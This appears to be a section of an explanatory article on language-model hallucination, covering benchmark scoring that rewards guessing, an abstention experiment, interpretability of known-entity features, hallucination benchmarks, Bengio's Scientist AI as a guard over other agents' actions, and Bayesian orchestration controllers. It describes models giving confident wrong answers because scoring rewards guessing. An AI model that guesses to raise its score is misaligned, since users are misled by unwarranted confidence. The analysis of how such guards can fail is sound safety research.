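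A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would imitate its training text poorly. If "I don't know" is the answer to 5% of such questions in that text, δ is 95%. Kalai and colleagues therefore regard false answers as inevitable only for models that closely imitate text. Calibration in this sense means matching how often statements occur in the data, and a good chatbot should sacrifice it. Users need a different kind of calibration, in which the confidence a chatbot expresses matches how often it is right. A chatbot can have this even if it declines many questions.

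### Scoring that rewards guessing

Training chatbots further after pretraining considerably reduces their false answers. Kalai and colleagues argue that some persist because of how benchmarks score answers. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while declining earns zero. Guessing is therefore always the better strategy. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for declining, and the other gave only partial credit.

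If each wrong answer instead loses L points, an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − (1 − p)L, which is positive only if p exceeds L/(1 + L). Guessing is therefore worthwhile only when p is above 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. This is Chow's rule with a rejection cost of 1/(1 + L).

To find out whether ordinary scoring discourages caution, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple precaution on 4,326 factual questions. The model answers twice, compares the two answers, and declines if they are inconsistent. The following shares, in percent, can be worked out from their scores:

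| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Correct, with check | Wrong, with check | Declined, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 | 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 | 46 |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the wrong answers, but it also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who compares models by accuracy would reject it.

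They then put the scoring rule into each question. When the rule included a penalty, the models declined more often, and the check improved the score of every model at every penalty. With no penalty, the models used the second answer to pick the better of the two, which helped slightly. But without the check, all four models were overconfident even though the prompt stated the penalty. Their scores were negative at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by declining every question.

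This experiment shows that accuracy scores penalise a method that reduces false answers. It doesn't show how much of the problem in actual products comes from such scores, because developers also respond to users' complaints and to tests that penalise errors. Benchmark designers can easily state the penalty for errors, but Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely do.

### Familiar names and a default refusal

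If chatbots have an internal signal of missing knowledge, better incentives could teach them to use it. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) looked for such a signal in Google's Gemma 2 models using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features responded to the names of films, cities, songs and athletes the model had information about, and others responded to unfamiliar names. Strengthening the "unknown" features made the chatbot refuse questions about famous people, while strengthening the "known" features made it invent details about unknown people. The features came from the model before chat training, so pretraining had produced the signal and later training had connected it to refusal.

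*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When someone asks a question, a group of features that leads to "I can't answer" is active by default. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates other features that suppress this group, and the model answers. The model declines to answer about Michael Batkin, an invented name, because the group stays active. When the researchers artificially activated the features for a known answer, the model claimed that Batkin was a chess player.

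The mechanism can fail when the model recognises a name but lacks the requested fact. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named the AlexNet paper, which Karpathy did not write. The name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, but the model could not recall a correct title. This resembles the familiarity hypothesis for images, which holds that a detector responds to familiar features and can miss what is new. Both studies used models several generations old, and current ones may work differently.

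*PhantomBench* (2026) provides another sign that models don't use all the information they have. It tested six smaller open models on concepts that do not exist. The models invented an answer 33.4% of the time when asked what a concept meant, but wrongly said yes only 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed. So in many cases, a model could identify a concept as fictitious but still defined it when asked for its meaning.

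The overall rate at which models made up answers ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3. But the models that declined to answer more often on invented concepts also tended to decline more often on real ones. Some of the difference between models is therefore due to general caution, which reduces false answers without improving recognition of unfamiliar concepts.

### False answers from the newest models

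A test of factual knowledge has to count refusals as well as errors. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) contains 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Its net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer neither raises nor lowers the score. Artificial Analysis (2025), the company behind the test, reported in the first results that all but three models were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one.

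A year later, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which leaves out questions that had become too easy, ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first. The model answers 79% correctly and has a net score of 67, which implies that about 12% of its answers are wrong. On the older question set, its predecessor, Fable 5.1, answered 67% correctly and had a net score of 43, which implies about 24% were wrong. The new set is harder for most models, so the improvement is probably real.

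Fable 5.2 still gives a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it cannot answer correctly (12 of the remaining 21 percentage points). This share is the test's hallucination rate. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest rate, at 4%, which means they decline almost all the questions they cannot answer correctly. In December 2025, TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reported that Gemini 3 Flash, an earlier Google model, had a rate of 91% on the older questions.

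A low hallucination rate doesn't by itself show that a model recognises the limits of its knowledge, since a model that declines every question has a rate of zero. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. The Gemini 4 versions also appear to give up some correct answers. Fable 5.2, at different settings, has the top three net scores, the third of which is 64. A model with a net score of at most 64 and a hallucination rate of 4% can have at most about 66% of its answers correct.

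Which approach is better depends on the cost of an error. The table compares Fable 5.2 with a hypothetical cautious model that answers 60% correctly and has a hallucination rate of 4%, assuming that neither changes its behaviour with the penalty:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Fable 5.2 | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79 | 60 |
| 1 | 67 | 58 |
| 3 | 43 | 55 |
| 9 | −29 | 46 |

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the current GPT-6.2 Astra, had a net score of 44 on the older questions, one point ahead of Fable 5.1. OpenAI also publishes its own hallucination rate. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), the launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra first gave a rate of 4.2%, and a version a few hours later gave 2%. The figure for the older GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 12.2% to 9.4% at the same time. OpenAI said the changes were fixes to give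 its best estimate of performance. Because the rate can halve depending on how it is measured, it is hard to compare with anyone else's.

Even the ranking of two models can depend on the test. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* gave 57 models 200 invented names of microbes and let them answer "NA" for unknown species. The models made up an answer in 33.6% of cases overall, with rates from 0.5% for GPT-5-nano to 92% for a small Llama model. The rate for GPT-5, which is much larger than GPT-5-nano, was 2.5%. The order was reversed on a different benchmark, described in The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, where GPT-5-nano hallucinated at a rate of 85.1% and GPT-5 at 71.8%. Declining to answer about an invented species when the prompt offers that option is evidently much easier than avoiding hallucinations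 on the second benchmark.

### Scientist AI

Better scoring would train a chatbot to use whatever signs of uncertainty it already has. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed building uncertainty into the design in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their Scientist AI would have no goals of its own and take no actions. One part would generate explanations of the available data, and another would answer questions by averaging over them:

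p(answer | question, data) = Σ p(answer | question, explanation) × p(explanation | data)

A Bayesian neural network averages in the same way, but over settings of its weights. Explanations are a more natural way to represent uncertainty about the world than weights are, because two networks with very different weights may make identical predictions, while two explanations of an illness or an accident usually make different ones.

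Bengio and colleagues intend such a system to help with research and to check the actions of other AI systems. A related proposal, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, relies on explanations that are cautious but still plausible. Suppose three explanations of a situation have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and the probability that an action would cause harm is 0.1% under the first, 20% under the second and 90% under the third. The weighted average risk is 2.8%, so a guard with a limit of 5% would allow the action. If the guard instead uses the highest risk under any explanation at least a twentieth as probable as the leading one, the risk is 20% and it blocks the action.

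Bengio founded a non-profit organisation, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea. The 2025 proposal is a research plan and does not report a trained system. The main practical obstacle is that there are far too many possible explanations to enumerate, so Bengio and colleagues want to train neural networks to approximate the probabilities. But these networks are also learned predictors, so their estimates could be wrong on unfamiliar questions, like any other network's. Nobody could check the estimates against the exact posterior in a realistic case.

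Choosing a prior is also difficult. A natural choice is to favour short explanations, for instance by halving the prior probability for each additional bit of length. An explanation that is 20 bits longer must then make the data about a million times more probable to be equally credible. But an explanation's length depends on the language it is written in, much as a density depends on the scale of measurement. Plentiful data can overcome a poor prior, but the most important safety questions often concern rare events, for which there is little data.

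### Bayesian coordination of ordinary models

A narrower proposal leaves the language models as they are. Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: agentic AI orchestration should be Bayes-consistent* for Bayesian reasoning in the software layer that decides which model or tool to use next, when to stop and when to ask a person. They consider a full posterior over a language model's weights out of reach for realistic systems. They also cite evidence that ordinary language models do not already reason in a Bayesian way, since the models' predictions from a series of examples violated conditions that Bayes' rule implies.

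The coordinating layer, or controller, needs only a belief about the task, such as whether a piece of code will pass its tests. It treats every message z from a model or tool i as evidence about the outcome y:

new belief(y) ∝ old belief(y) × pᵢ(z|y)^αᵢ

Here pᵢ(z|y) is how often that source sends such a message when the outcome is y. The controller learns this frequency from past tasks. The exponent αᵢ reduces the weight of unreliable sources.

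Suppose the controller starts with a 50% belief that a program works, and a reviewing model approves 80% of working programs and 40% of faulty ones. One approval doubles the odds and raises the belief to 67%. Five independent approvals would raise it to 97%. But if all five come from the same model reading the same code, the last four may add nothing, in which case the belief should stay at 67%. Naive Bayes becomes overconfident in the same way when features duplicate each other. Raising each approval's likelihood to the power 0.2 would correct the error exactly in this example, but in practice the exponent depends on an estimate of how strongly the messages depend on each other.

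The controller then uses this belief to decide what to do. Suppose releasing faulty code carries a loss of 20 units, and a human review that finds every fault carries a loss of 1. If the controller has a 90% belief that the code is correct, the expected loss from releasing it is 2 units, so the controller asks for the review. At 97%, the expected loss is 0.6, and it releases the code. A language model's confidence in its next token can't replace this calculation, because the model may assign a high probability to particular wording when the outcome of the task is uncertain.

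This kind of controller needs little computation compared with sampling the weights of a large model. Computing the exact value of every possible further query would be too slow, so Papamarkou and colleagues suggest looking only one step ahead or training a model to estimate the benefit. Their examples are designs, not experiments. They concede that prompts and fixed workflows do well on short, low-stakes tasks, and that there is little evidence so far that lacking an explicit probability model limits current systems.

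### When the right explanation is missing

Both proposals divide probability among the explanations under consideration. In one example from Papamarkou and colleagues, several models are used to investigate why a computer system failed, and the candidate causes are a memory leak, a timing error between processes and a change in an outside service. Suppose the real cause is an expired security certificate. The evidence might have a probability of 10⁻⁶ given a memory leak and 10⁻⁷ given either of the other candidates. If all three started out equally likely, the memory leak now has a probability of 83%, although none of the three explains the evidence well.

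The division in Bayes' rule has the same effect as the softmax, which forces a picture of a teapot into the classes cat, chicken and dog. The controller could also check whether the evidence is improbable under all the explanations, but the raw probability would be as hard to interpret as the likelihood of an image, because a detailed log file has a tiny probability even under the correct explanation. Adding "some other cause" to the list helps only if the controller can estimate how probable the evidence would be in that case. With an estimate of 10⁻⁵ and equal priors, the unknown cause would get a probability of 89%. Past failures with unexpected causes could provide such an estimate, as outlier images do for a classifier.

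Papamarkou and colleagues recommend weakening the updates and handing the decision to a person when the controller's predictions stop matching the outcomes. This comparison requires known outcomes, which are available for software tests but arrive too late for a rare disaster.

Scientist AI would generate its own explanations rather than depend on a fixed list, but it could consider only those its networks produce. If two explanations fit all past data equally well and only one predicts that an action will cause harm, the cautious rule blocks the action as long as that explanation remains plausible. If the system never generates that explanation, the rule approves the action.
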